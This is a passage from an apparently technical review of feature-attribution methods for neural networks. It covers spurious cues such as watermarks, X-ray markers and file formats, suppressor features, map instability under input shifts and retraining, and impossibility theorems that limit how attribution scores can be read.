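Another experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 on balanced pictures, so they relied heavily on lightness. Yet four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not lightness had been informative during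 training.

Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the confounded networks. A good detector of spurious cues should do this, although deconvolution does badly on other tests.

### Features that help without being informative

A model can have a good reason to use a feature that says nothing about the answer by itself. Imagine that a shop wants to know the weight of a parcel's contents, y. The scale shows the contents plus the box, and a label shows the weight of the empty box, d:

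x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

If the shop picks boxes at random, x₂ alone is no help in guessing y. But the best model subtracts it:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = y

A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor because it lets the model remove noise from another feature. If the contents weigh 3 kg and the box weighs 2 kg, the inputs are 5 and 2 and the output is 3. With a baseline of zeros, gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give scores of 5 and −2. These scores are faithful, since the model uses x₂. But a manager would be wrong to conclude from the −2 that heavy boxes tend to have light contents.

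A watermark can play the same role. Where it covers a dog's ear, the pixels mix ear and watermark, and a network that recognises the watermark can partly undo the mixing. This would make the watermark useful even when it is equally common on cats and dogs.

Clark and colleagues hold that an attribution method should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the answer. That would suit someone looking for spurious cues, but it conflicts with faithfulness, because a map that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide half of what the parcel model does. A high score on a faithful map, however, doesn't always mean the feature should be removed. The researchers mention a model that predicts reoffending and includes race or sex only to remove their influence from other features. An auditor who sees a high score for sex and deletes that feature could bring the influence back.

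### How much follows from the re-test?

The conclusion that salience dominates rests on the assumption that the watermark should matter much less to networks for which it was not a useful clue. The AUROC table casts doubt on that assumption. The AUROC of networks trained on unmarked pictures dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their predictions. It dropped further, to 0.85, when most of the watermarks were on pictures of dogs, which suggests that the mark made these networks less likely to classify a picture as a dog. A faithful map of these networks should therefore highlight the watermark.

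The watermark could therefore affect all three groups of networks, as a clue for one, something to subtract for another and a distraction for the third. Faithful maps could then show similar importance in all three. Clark and colleagues considered suppression and novelty as explanations but rejected each because it would predict a different order of the three groups. However, a mixture of causes need not produce any of those orders, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't completely rule out a contribution from novelty or informativeness.

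Taking absolute values also discarded the signs, which might have separated the groups. The watermark should count towards "dog" in nearly every picture if the network uses it as a clue, but should often count against "dog" if it merely distracts the network.

The 2–3% figure is also lower than it might be because it includes pictures without the watermark, and training made little difference to their maps. For marked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply roughly 10% for Integrated Gradients and nearly 20% for the αβ-rule. All five methods gave the watermark reliably more importance after confounded training than after balanced training, although the gap was small. The experiment also used only one simple type of network, with the methods at their default settings.

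The horse photograph is further evidence that maps don't depend only on the picture. Both classifiers were given the same photograph, but only one classifier's map highlighted the tag. This comparison is also confounded, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had to use different LRP rules for the two classifiers.

So the maps do depend partly on the network. But an auditor usually has only one network, with no matching network known to be free of the problem. If its map gives a watermark 1.8 times the average importance, the auditor can't tell whether the network relies on the watermark, because a network that doesn't could give it 1.7 times the average. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), for example, reports that a variant of LRP highlights the horse tag in VGG-16 too, and treats this as confirmation that the network relies on the tag. The highlighting is a reason to check for that reliance,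 but it can't confirm it.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied whether maps help people find faults in trained networks. They trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could then sort animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. Most maps correctly gave the background a lot of importance.

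But this didn't reliably help people. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog pictures, a network's answers and a set of maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants rejected a network trained on wrong labels more clearly, but mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

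In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how well explanations work when the user doesn't know which cue to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds, and planted one of three cues in the pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if adding it to pictures from other classes switched the network's answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. In a normal network, adding the cue caused this switch less than 10% of the time.

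The researchers then compared the maps for tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlights nothing except the tag. They used SSIM, for which 1 means that two images are identical. The results for the dog pictures were:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

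The normal network's maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly as the reliant network's maps did, and slightly more strongly with plain gradients. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, for example), so false alarms are not equally likely in every case. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

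A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. For these pictures, maps from networks that relied on the tag and from normal networks had a similarity of 0.32–0.42 with three of the methods, and 0.64–0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not alert anyone. By their own rule of thumb, however, values of 0.2–0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But a user with only one network has no second map to compare, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

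They also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers and warned some of them about possible spurious cues. For a network that relied on such a cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning. The maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the network. Only TCAV did, and only among people who had been warned. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

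Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that maps contain more information than people can see. Using two collections of simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on a cue and 100 that didn't, and then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their Integrated Gradients maps. They did this for each of three cues. On maps from new networks, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time for one collection and 99–100% for the other. In the easier collection, it succeeded even on pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing odd.

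Learning a spurious cue therefore leaves traces in the maps, but to recognize them, Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of networks, some that had learned the cue and some that had not. Someone who knows enough about a cue to assemble such networks can test for it directly.

A trojan is a hidden rule, planted deliberately, that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet network by altering a small share of its training pictures. One made the network classify 95.8% of pictures with a smiley-face sticker as "bullfrog". They then ran 16 attribution methods on pictures containing sticker triggers and compared each map with the area of the sticker. Most of the methods struggled to locate the sticker better than an edge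 detector did.

This measure is strict, since a map that highlights only one corner of the sticker matches its area poorly but could still alert a person to it. A more basic limitation is that the researchers supplied pictures containing the sticker. Someone checking a network for trojans doesn't usually have such pictures, and without them an attribution method has no sticker to highlight.

Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that try to construct the trigger from scratch by searching for images that produce the suspicious answer. For each method, 100 people used the results to try to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did considerably better, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. Real faults may be even harder to find, because networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

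### A cue with no location

A heatmap shows where a cue is, which may not help when the cue is spread over the whole picture. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) describe such a cue in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, and it scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a standard measure called PR-AUC. But the real photographs were in WebP format and the generated ones in JPEG. When the researchers converted the generated test pictures to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, because the detector had mostly been recognising traces of the file format.

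The researchers first tried to fix this by converting the generated training pictures to WebP as well. The new detector scored 0.9976 on converted pictures but caught only 24.7% of generated pictures in their original files. The review site had already compressed the real photographs, so the detector had learned to recognise the researchers' conversion instead. Putting both kinds of pictures through the same final conversion solved the problem.

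The researchers found all this by changing the files and measuring the output. They then tested whether heatmaps could serve as evidence for a detector's verdict. A map passed if deleting the areas it highlighted lowered the detector's score more than deleting those highlighted by a random map. For the detector from the failed repair, no method passed on edited photographs. That detector called 96 out of 100 of them real, so it hardly reacted to the edits and left little for a map to explain. For the final detector, 12 of 17 maps passed on edited photographs and 8 on fully generated ones, but none of the Grad-CAM variants showed an advantage on either.

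Whether there is anything for a map to show can thus depend on the detector as much as on the method. A moderator who sees only a verdict and a heatmap can't tell which kind of detector was used. Kuturin and colleagues also point out that beating a random map doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

### Removing the cue

The strongest evidence in all these studies comes from changing the cue and measuring the output. Researchers used this method to show that the horse classifier relied on the copyright tag, the X-ray networks on markers, and the image detector on file formats. Before they drew any maps, Clark and colleagues also knew which networks used the watermark, because they had measured the networks' performance on different test pictures.

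Unlike attribution scores alone, a direct test can distinguish a spurious cue from a suppressor. Suppose the shop weighs the contents without the 2 kg box. The scale reading falls from 5 to 3 and the box weight from 2 to 0, so the model's output stays at 3. The box never influenced the answer, although its label had a score of −2. Occlusion changes only the label, which raises the output to 5, but this corresponds to a parcel whose box weighs both 2 kg and 0 kg. Similarly, the networks that Clark and colleagues trained on balanced pictures did equally well with and without watermarks, so they had no dependence on the watermark that needed fixing.

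The edit has to be realistic, and it needs a control. Cutting out a marker leaves a hole that a network may react to, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between X-rays and compared the effect with that of swapping random patches. Some cues are hard to edit. The networks in their study also responded to how patients were positioned, which affects the whole X-ray. The researchers could test this only roughly, by moving the collarbone area to the top of the image, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

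Testing a network on data from elsewhere doesn't require anyone to guess the cue, but it misses cues present in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in X-rays from other hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both datasets, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still perform well on the outside data.

Before researchers can test directly whether a network relies on a particular cue, they have to identify that cue, and maps can help. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to do this on a larger scale, by sorting the maps of a whole collection of pictures into groups that look alike. For the Fisher vector classifier, it separated horse pictures with a highlighted tag from those with a highlighted horse or hurdle. It also found an unexpected group among the deep network's maps of aeroplanes,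 in which the borders of the picture were important. The software had padded these pictures to make them square, usually with plain blue sky. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed considerably. They had previously inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

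## Do the maps stay the same when nothing relevant changes?

A map can draw an auditor's attention to a cue that nobody suspected, such as the padded borders of the aeroplane pictures. Before acting on it, she would want to know whether the border would still be bright if someone had stored the pictures in another format, retrained the network or run the software again. Any of these seemingly irrelevant changes can alter the map, even when the network's answers stay the same.

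### Adding a constant to the input

Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin adds about 273 to every number and changes nothing about the weather. Suppose that a model doubles its input, f(x) = 2x, and that someone adds 3 to all the data, so that the new input is z = x + 3. To give the same outputs as before, the model has to become:

g(z) = 2(z − 3) = 2z − 6

An input of x = 1 is now z = 4. The scores for the two models are:

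| | f(x) at x = 1 | g(z) at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved from 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 |

Gradient times input goes up because it multiplies the same slope by a larger number. Integrated Gradients gives 8 because the output rises by 8 from g(0) = −6. But z = 0 corresponds to x = −3, so a baseline of zero no longer represents the same input. The original baseline, x = 0, is now z = 3, and using that gives a score of 2 again.

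Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this on a network that reads MNIST digits, with pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made a second network that took pixels coded from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and they adjusted the biases in its first layer to compensate for the shift. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps, because zero meant black for the first network and white for the second. With the darkest value in the data as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both.

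Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method must be unaffected by such shifts, a property they call input invariance. When they tried a shift that differed from pixel to pixel, a uniformly black baseline failed too. For Integrated Gradients, this looks more like misuse than a fault in the formula, because shifting the baseline by the same amounts would restore the old scores. Gradient times input has no baseline to correct. Misusing Integrated Gradients this way is easy because many image networks take pictures from which the software has subtracted the average colour, so a default baseline of zeros represents that colour, not black.

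### Changing the picture slightly

Small changes to the input are harder to judge, because the input really is different afterwards. Suppose the two sensors of the fire alarm, which reports the higher reading, show 2.01 and 2. A moment later they show 2 and 2.01. The output is 2.01 both times, but some of the scores jump:

| Method | Readings 2.01 and 2 | Readings 2 and 2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
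| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 2.01, 0 | 0, 2.01 |
| Shapley value, baseline of zeros | 1.01, 1 | 1, 1.01 |

The gradient is correct in both cases, since the alarm first follows one sensor and then the other. A ReLU network behaves like very many such switches. According to Sarpong and Commey, its output consists of sloping pieces joined at their edges, so the output changes continuously, but the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps from one piece to the next.

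In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in 512 ImageNet photographs by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The network's predictions stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed. But for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients alike, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

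The change looks smaller than it sounds. Two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. A reader may draw the same conclusion from both maps about whether the network responded to the dog or the sofa, but won't if they read the brightest spots one by one. People can also exploit this sensitivity to make explanations deliberately misleading.

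Methods that don't use gradients can also be unstable. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to MNIST digits. The noise barely changed the network's class probabilities, but the explanations varied considerably, and those from LIME varied most.

### Is the method fragile, or the network?

If two nearly identical inputs get different gradient maps, the network's sensitivity differs between them, so Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are faulty.

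A single neuron shows what this depends on. If its output is h(w·x), where h is the nonlinear step, the gradient is:

h′(w·x) × w

If h is a straight line, h′ is constant and the map never changes. The more sharply h bends, and the larger the weights, the more the map can change when x does. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives this for plain gradients and a similar result for Integrated Gradients. These results suggest that the training method affects how steady a network's maps are. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), even the size of the training steps affects this steadiness.

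In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen compared ordinary networks with "robust" ones, which were trained to ignore small changes to pixels. They drew gradient maps of 1,735 photographs before and after adding noise. For a picture of a goblet, the similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was 0.47 with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.81 with the robust version. With GoogLeNet, it was 0.22 for the ordinary version and 0.74 for the robust one. The method was the same each time, so the improvement came from the network. However, the robust ResNet-50 was less accurate, classifying 56% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

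Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that a method can score badly on the usual tests because of weaknesses in the network. Two pictures that look alike to a person may not be alike for the network. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies to which they had added faint noise. They propose counting two pictures as similar only if the network also gives them similar class scores, and they train an image generator to produce such pictures. They then compared well-trained and badly trained networks. On small photographs, an older test ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good network (84% accuracy) but fourth for the bad one (57%). The new test ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

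The reply is right that a test of methods shouldn't depend on how well someone trained the network. But it is a weaker explanation for the earlier results, because Ghorbani and colleagues had already checked that the answer and the confidence stayed about the same. The new definition is also loose. In Kiourti and colleagues' examples, class scores can differ by up to 5, which is enough to change the odds of a class about 150-fold if the other scores stay the same. Even identical outputs can have different reasons behind them, as in the alarm example.

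A steady map isn't necessarily faithful. Kiourti and colleagues also removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the drop in output matched those pixels' scores. SmoothGrad was the second steadiest method but did worst on this check, while Integrated Gradients did better despite being unsteady. Smoothing can also hide real differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues found that averaging over more noisy copies made SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary network look more like the gradient maps of the robust network, although the two networks behave differently. A theorem also shows that making explanations robust can conflict with telling people what to change to get a different decision.

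### Training the network again

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce two different networks. For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of a network called ResNet18 on ten classes of photographs. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%. Yet when the researchers looked for pairs of gradient maps that differed strongly, they found pairs for the same image of a golf ball with almost no highlighted area in common.

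To measure the variation, they calculated each pixel's average score over the 30 networks (μ) and its standard deviation (σ), and compared the two over the whole picture:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. If a pixel scores 3 in one network and −1 in another, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 2, so the ratio is ½. Below 1, there is more variation between networks than there is signal common to them. The averages for ResNet18 were:

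| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 |
| Plain gradient | 0.589 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 |
| SmoothGrad (applied to Integrated Gradients) | 0.681 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 |
| LIME | 0.997 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 |

Grad-CAM's lead is probably smaller than it appears. Its final ReLU removes negative scores, so a pixel's scores from different networks can't cancel out. If a pixel scores 0 in one network and 2 in another, the ratio is 1. If it scores −1 and 1, the ratio is 0, even though the scores are just as far apart. Woerl and colleagues also found Grad-CAM maps of the same dog that could lead people to different conclusions.

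Their remedy is to train many networks and average the maps. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 networks reduces it by a factor of about 5.5, and averaging 50 by a factor of about 7. This suits their purpose, which is to learn about the world. For example, a pathologist might train networks to predict the course of a cancer from tissue images in order to find out which features of the tissue matter. But an average over 30 networks doesn't describe any one of them, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to approve the network that a hospital is about to install.

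Combining maps of many pictures from one network may give stable results with less computation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks regions of the picture by importance and compares the rankings from different networks across a whole dataset. Most of these comparisons hardly changed when the researchers retrained the networks, even though single maps can change.

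### Choosing another type of model

For tabular data, people can choose between quite different types of model that perform about equally well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases in which all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons between two models, the rank correlation of their SHAP scores was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In the COMPAS data, for defendants whom both types of model rated as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions for one type and age for the other.

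A tree-based model can represent interactions between features, which logistic regression can't do without extra inputs, so some difference is expected. But the study probably overstates it. It calculated the scores with TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the model. When it used LIME for both, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two averages was 0.08 instead of 0.26. The study attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations. "The same answer" also means only the same yes or no, and a model that gives a probability of 51% may well rely on different features from one that gives 99%.

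The study also reports that retraining XGBoost, a tree-based model, with a different random seed left the rankings exactly the same. This probably means that the seed had no effect at the default settings and the study compared identical models. For two neural networks of the same type, the correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that retraining made the ranking of features unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. These were rankings of overall importance, not explanations of single predictions. The instability comes from correlated features, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, because a model can rely on either one.

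### Should equally good models have the same explanation?

In the earlier loan example, an applicant's house size always equals income on the scale used. Suppose one model returns income and another returns house size, so they agree on every real applicant. For someone with a value of 1 for both, the marginal Shapley values for income and house size are 1 and 0 under the first model, and 0 and 1 under the second. Both explanations are correct because the models use different columns of the table.

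In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that if two models make similar predictions in different ways, their explanations should differ too. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) If the explanations were the same, an auditor could not tell a lending model that uses sex from one that doesn't, and would have no reason to prefer the second.

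But they also hold that explanations should not depend on how a model treats inputs that never occur. The two requirements conflict here because the loan models differ only for applicants whose house doesn't match their income, and no such applicants exist. Conditional Shapley values meet the second requirement by giving each feature ½ under both models, but the auditor can't tell from them which column a model uses.

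Whether the change is a fault therefore depends on what someone wants to claim. "This model relied on your income" can be true even if next month's model relies on something else. "Low income is why people like you are turned down" is a claim about more than one model, and an explanation that changes with the random seed can't support it. Caraker and colleagues similarly say that SHAP correctly calculates the scores for each model, and that the problem is relying on a single model. When scores were averaged over at least 25 retrained models, fewer than 1% of the rankings flipped, but interchangeable features came out tied. Woerl and colleagues write that the variation doesn't make attributions wrong, though some of them must be incomplete.

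### Changing the settings of the method

Even with one model, one picture and one method, the map can change with the settings the user chooses. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background and ran occlusion with patches of different sizes. With patches 5, 17 or 29 pixels wide, the map was blank, because covering so little of the ball didn't change the network's answer. When the ball was only 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. Each map correctly records the effect of covering parts of the picture with a patch of that size, but in a real photograph nobody knows in advance which size suits the object.

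The filling of the patch also affects the map. In the radar study of floods, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, changing the size, shape or filling of the patches produced some maps that contradicted each other. Calm water looks dark on radar, so a patch filled with the lowest value may add water to the picture when the user meant to remove information.

For Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline can change whether the method scores better or worse than a rival. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested several methods on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a measure called DiffID on which higher is better. With a baseline of zeros, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 and a variant called GIG scored 0.254. With a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.304 and GIG scored 0.288.

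Random seeds and sample sizes are different, because nobody means to ask about a particular set of random numbers. Yet Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's map of a single picture often changed when they reran it with a different seed, which changed the masks. Averages over many pictures hide this variation. On one common measure of map quality, the seed hardly affected LIME's average score, while the number of patches affected it about 130 times as much. A researcher who reports only the average may therefore miss variation that matters to a doctor reading a single scan. Using robust networks didn't consistently make LIME or occlusion maps steadier, perhaps because these networks can ignore small changes to pixels but not the removal of whole patches.

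SHAP can have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant whom a credit model turns down with high confidence. In one run, her top three features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same model and application, they are her savings, current account and credit history. Each run drew a new sample of other customers to fill in the missing features. The researchers used samples of 100, which is also common in the official tutorials. Sometimes the scores changed little in size, but the order of the top features changed a lot. On the larger datasets, rerunning SHAP generally caused more disagreement than retraining the model.

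Unlike the differences between retrained models, this variation can't come from the model, which hasn't changed. Larger samples help, but they take more computation. With samples of 100, a single run over 9,000 applicants already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Replacing the customers with a few typical profiles takes less computation and makes the results much steadier, but Hwang and colleagues found that these scores could be far from the ones they got using all the customers. They recommend treating one run as a single draw from a range of possible explanations. A bank could follow this advice by repeating the calculation and reporting only the features that stay near the top, but an applicant who receives one list can't tell whether the bank has done so.

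## What has been proved about the limits of attribution?

A bank can make its SHAP scores steadier by using a larger sample of customers, and a better baseline or a less erratic network may remove other faults in attributions. But some limits remain however carefully someone calculates the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved the best-known one in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It applies when people use complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, to infer how a model would respond to a small change in a feature. If they know only that the model belongs to a rich enough class, no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

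### Two models with the same score

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk, in percent, that a customer will default on a loan. Its only input is income, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and one particular applicant has 1. She wants to know whether earning slightly more would lower her risk. Here are two models the bank might be using:

A(x) = 3 − 2.75·ReLU(x) + 3.75·ReLU(x − 0.8)

B(x) = 3 − 2.25·ReLU(x) + 1.25·ReLU(x − 0.8)

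| Income | Risk under A | Risk under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Both models output 3 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Income is the only feature, so completeness gives it a score of −2 in both. The applicant would naturally take the negative score to mean that a higher income lowers her risk. This is correct for B, but A reaches its lowest point at 0.8 and is rising at 1, so under A a small pay rise would increase her risk.

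Two models can also get different scores even if they behave identically near the input. A third model, C(x) = x, gives the same risk as A for every income from 0.8 upwards. But its output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so its score for income is 1 instead of −2.

Linearity extends this result to models with many features. If a model adds up separate functions of its features, such as A(income) + g(age), a linear method uses only A to calculate the score for income, so that score is still −2 whatever g is. If the bank replaces A with B, all the scores stay the same, but the model responds to a pay rise in the opposite direction.

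### Why no reading of the scores is safe

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know which of two descriptions fits the model near the input, for example whether the risk falls or rises as income goes up. A test is any rule, however complicated, that uses only the scores and returns a probability of answering "falling".

The test's sensitivity is the probability that it returns "falling" when the risk is falling, and its specificity is the probability that it returns "rising" when the risk is rising. Both are guarantees, so each is the test's worst-case probability across the models in the class. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A biased coin that lands on "falling" 70% of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For any such coin, the two add up to 1.

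Now suppose that a test answers "falling" with probability p when it sees a score of −2. Model B is falling and gets the right answer with probability p, so the sensitivity can't be higher than p. Model A is rising and gets the right answer with probability 1 − p, so the specificity can't be higher than 1 − p. This gives the inequality in the theorem:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The obvious rule is to always read a negative score as "falling", which gives p = 1. This rule is right about every model like B but wrong about every model like A, so its specificity is 0.

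The proof needs a class of models that includes piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight pieces, as A and B are. ReLU networks can represent these functions. The proof also needs a region outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, where two models can differ without affecting their behaviour inside it. If the baseline were 0.9 instead of 0, income would get a score of 0.1 under A and −0.1 under B, and the signs would correctly indicate the directions.

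The same argument applies to someone who wants to know whether a network responds to a watermark at all. Suppose the output falls from 3 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.8 and then stays at 1. The feature's score at x = 1 is −2, but changing the feature slightly has no effect on the output. If the output instead falls from 1 to 0.8 and then rises back to 1 at x = 1, the score is 0, even though a small change in the feature would change the output.

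The flat case is an example of saturation, the problem that Sundararajan and colleagues built Integrated Gradients to solve. The method solves it by comparing the input with a distant baseline, which is also why its scores can't determine how the model behaves near the input. A score of −2 correctly describes the difference from the baseline under both A and B. The theorem concerns people who use that score to infer the model's behavior near the input.

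### Local changes and ordinary cases

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. At the applicant's income, the gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, which gives the right direction for both. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that the gradient succeeds at this task when the changes are small enough. How small they must be depends on the model. The gradient of A is a good guide to a fall in income from 1 to 0.9 but not to a fall from 1 to 0.5, because A's risk starts rising as income drops below 0.8 and reaches 1.625 at 0.5.

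An obvious objection is that worst cases may be rare. A bank that trained a model on real customers might almost never get one like A. Bilodeau and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that the sign of the score points in the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time even in a very simple family of models. (The proof takes the average of the baselines to be zero.)

This can happen even with a parabola. Suppose the output is (x − 1)² and the baseline is x = 0, where the output is 1. The output falls until x = 1, then rises and returns to 1 at x = 2. For every input between 1 and 2, the output is rising but still below its baseline value, so the score is negative.

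They also tested networks they had trained in the usual way to high accuracy, ten on each of eight datasets (five of tables and three of images). For various features, they compared the scores with how the network's output responded when the feature changed. One task was to judge whether the output rose or fell, and the other was to judge whether it changed or stayed flat.

Users of these scores must decide how high a score has to be to count as a "yes". A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. A ROC curve plots this trade-off for all thresholds, and random guessing gives a diagonal line. The results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to that diagonal, for example when the methods were used to predict the direction of change on a wine-quality dataset, or to pick out the features that mattered on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

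The tests did no better than guesses made without looking at the scores, even though some of the tests had an accuracy well above 50%. If 80% of pixels have no effect on the output, for example, someone who always answers "no effect" is right 80% of the time.

On the tabular data, simple methods that examine the model only close to the input could do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On the images, every method performed near chance. The theorem can explain this for the complete and linear methods, but the others must have failed for a different reason. The changes may have been too large for a local method, as with the fall in income from 1 to 0.5.

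### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can calculate SHAP scores can also run the model, and one more run would have been enough to tell A from B. At an income of 1.1, A predicts a risk of 1.1 and B predicts 0.9. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining exactly what you want to know, then changing the features accordingly and observing the output.

For a single feature, they give a formula for how many runs this takes. The user wants to know whether the output varies when the feature moves by up to δ in either direction. The test tries n values and reports a variation if the output ever changes. It has a specificity of 1, since a constant output never changes, and a sensitivity of:

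1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

ε sets the size of the variation the test must detect, and L is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. For example, if L = 1, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, the fraction is 0.2, so 10 runs give a sensitivity of about 0.89 and 20 runs give about 0.99.

This result assumes a limit on how steep the model is, while the impossibility theorem does not. The comparison is still fair, because neither A nor B is ever steeper than 2.75, so assuming a limit of 3, for instance, would not have helped anyone tell them apart by their scores.

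The number of runs this approach needs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives a figure of about 20,000 runs for ten features. Exact Shapley values for ten features need only 1,024 runs with a single baseline, or about 100,000 with a sample of 100 customers as baselines. If the number of runs for direct querying keeps growing at the same rate, 20 features would need about 400 million, and exhaustively testing the pixels in a photograph is infeasible.

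Most people, however, don't need an exhaustive test. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can treat the watermark as a single feature and test it by removing it, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays. The user has to know which feature to test, and a map can still help identify it.

### Recourse and robustness

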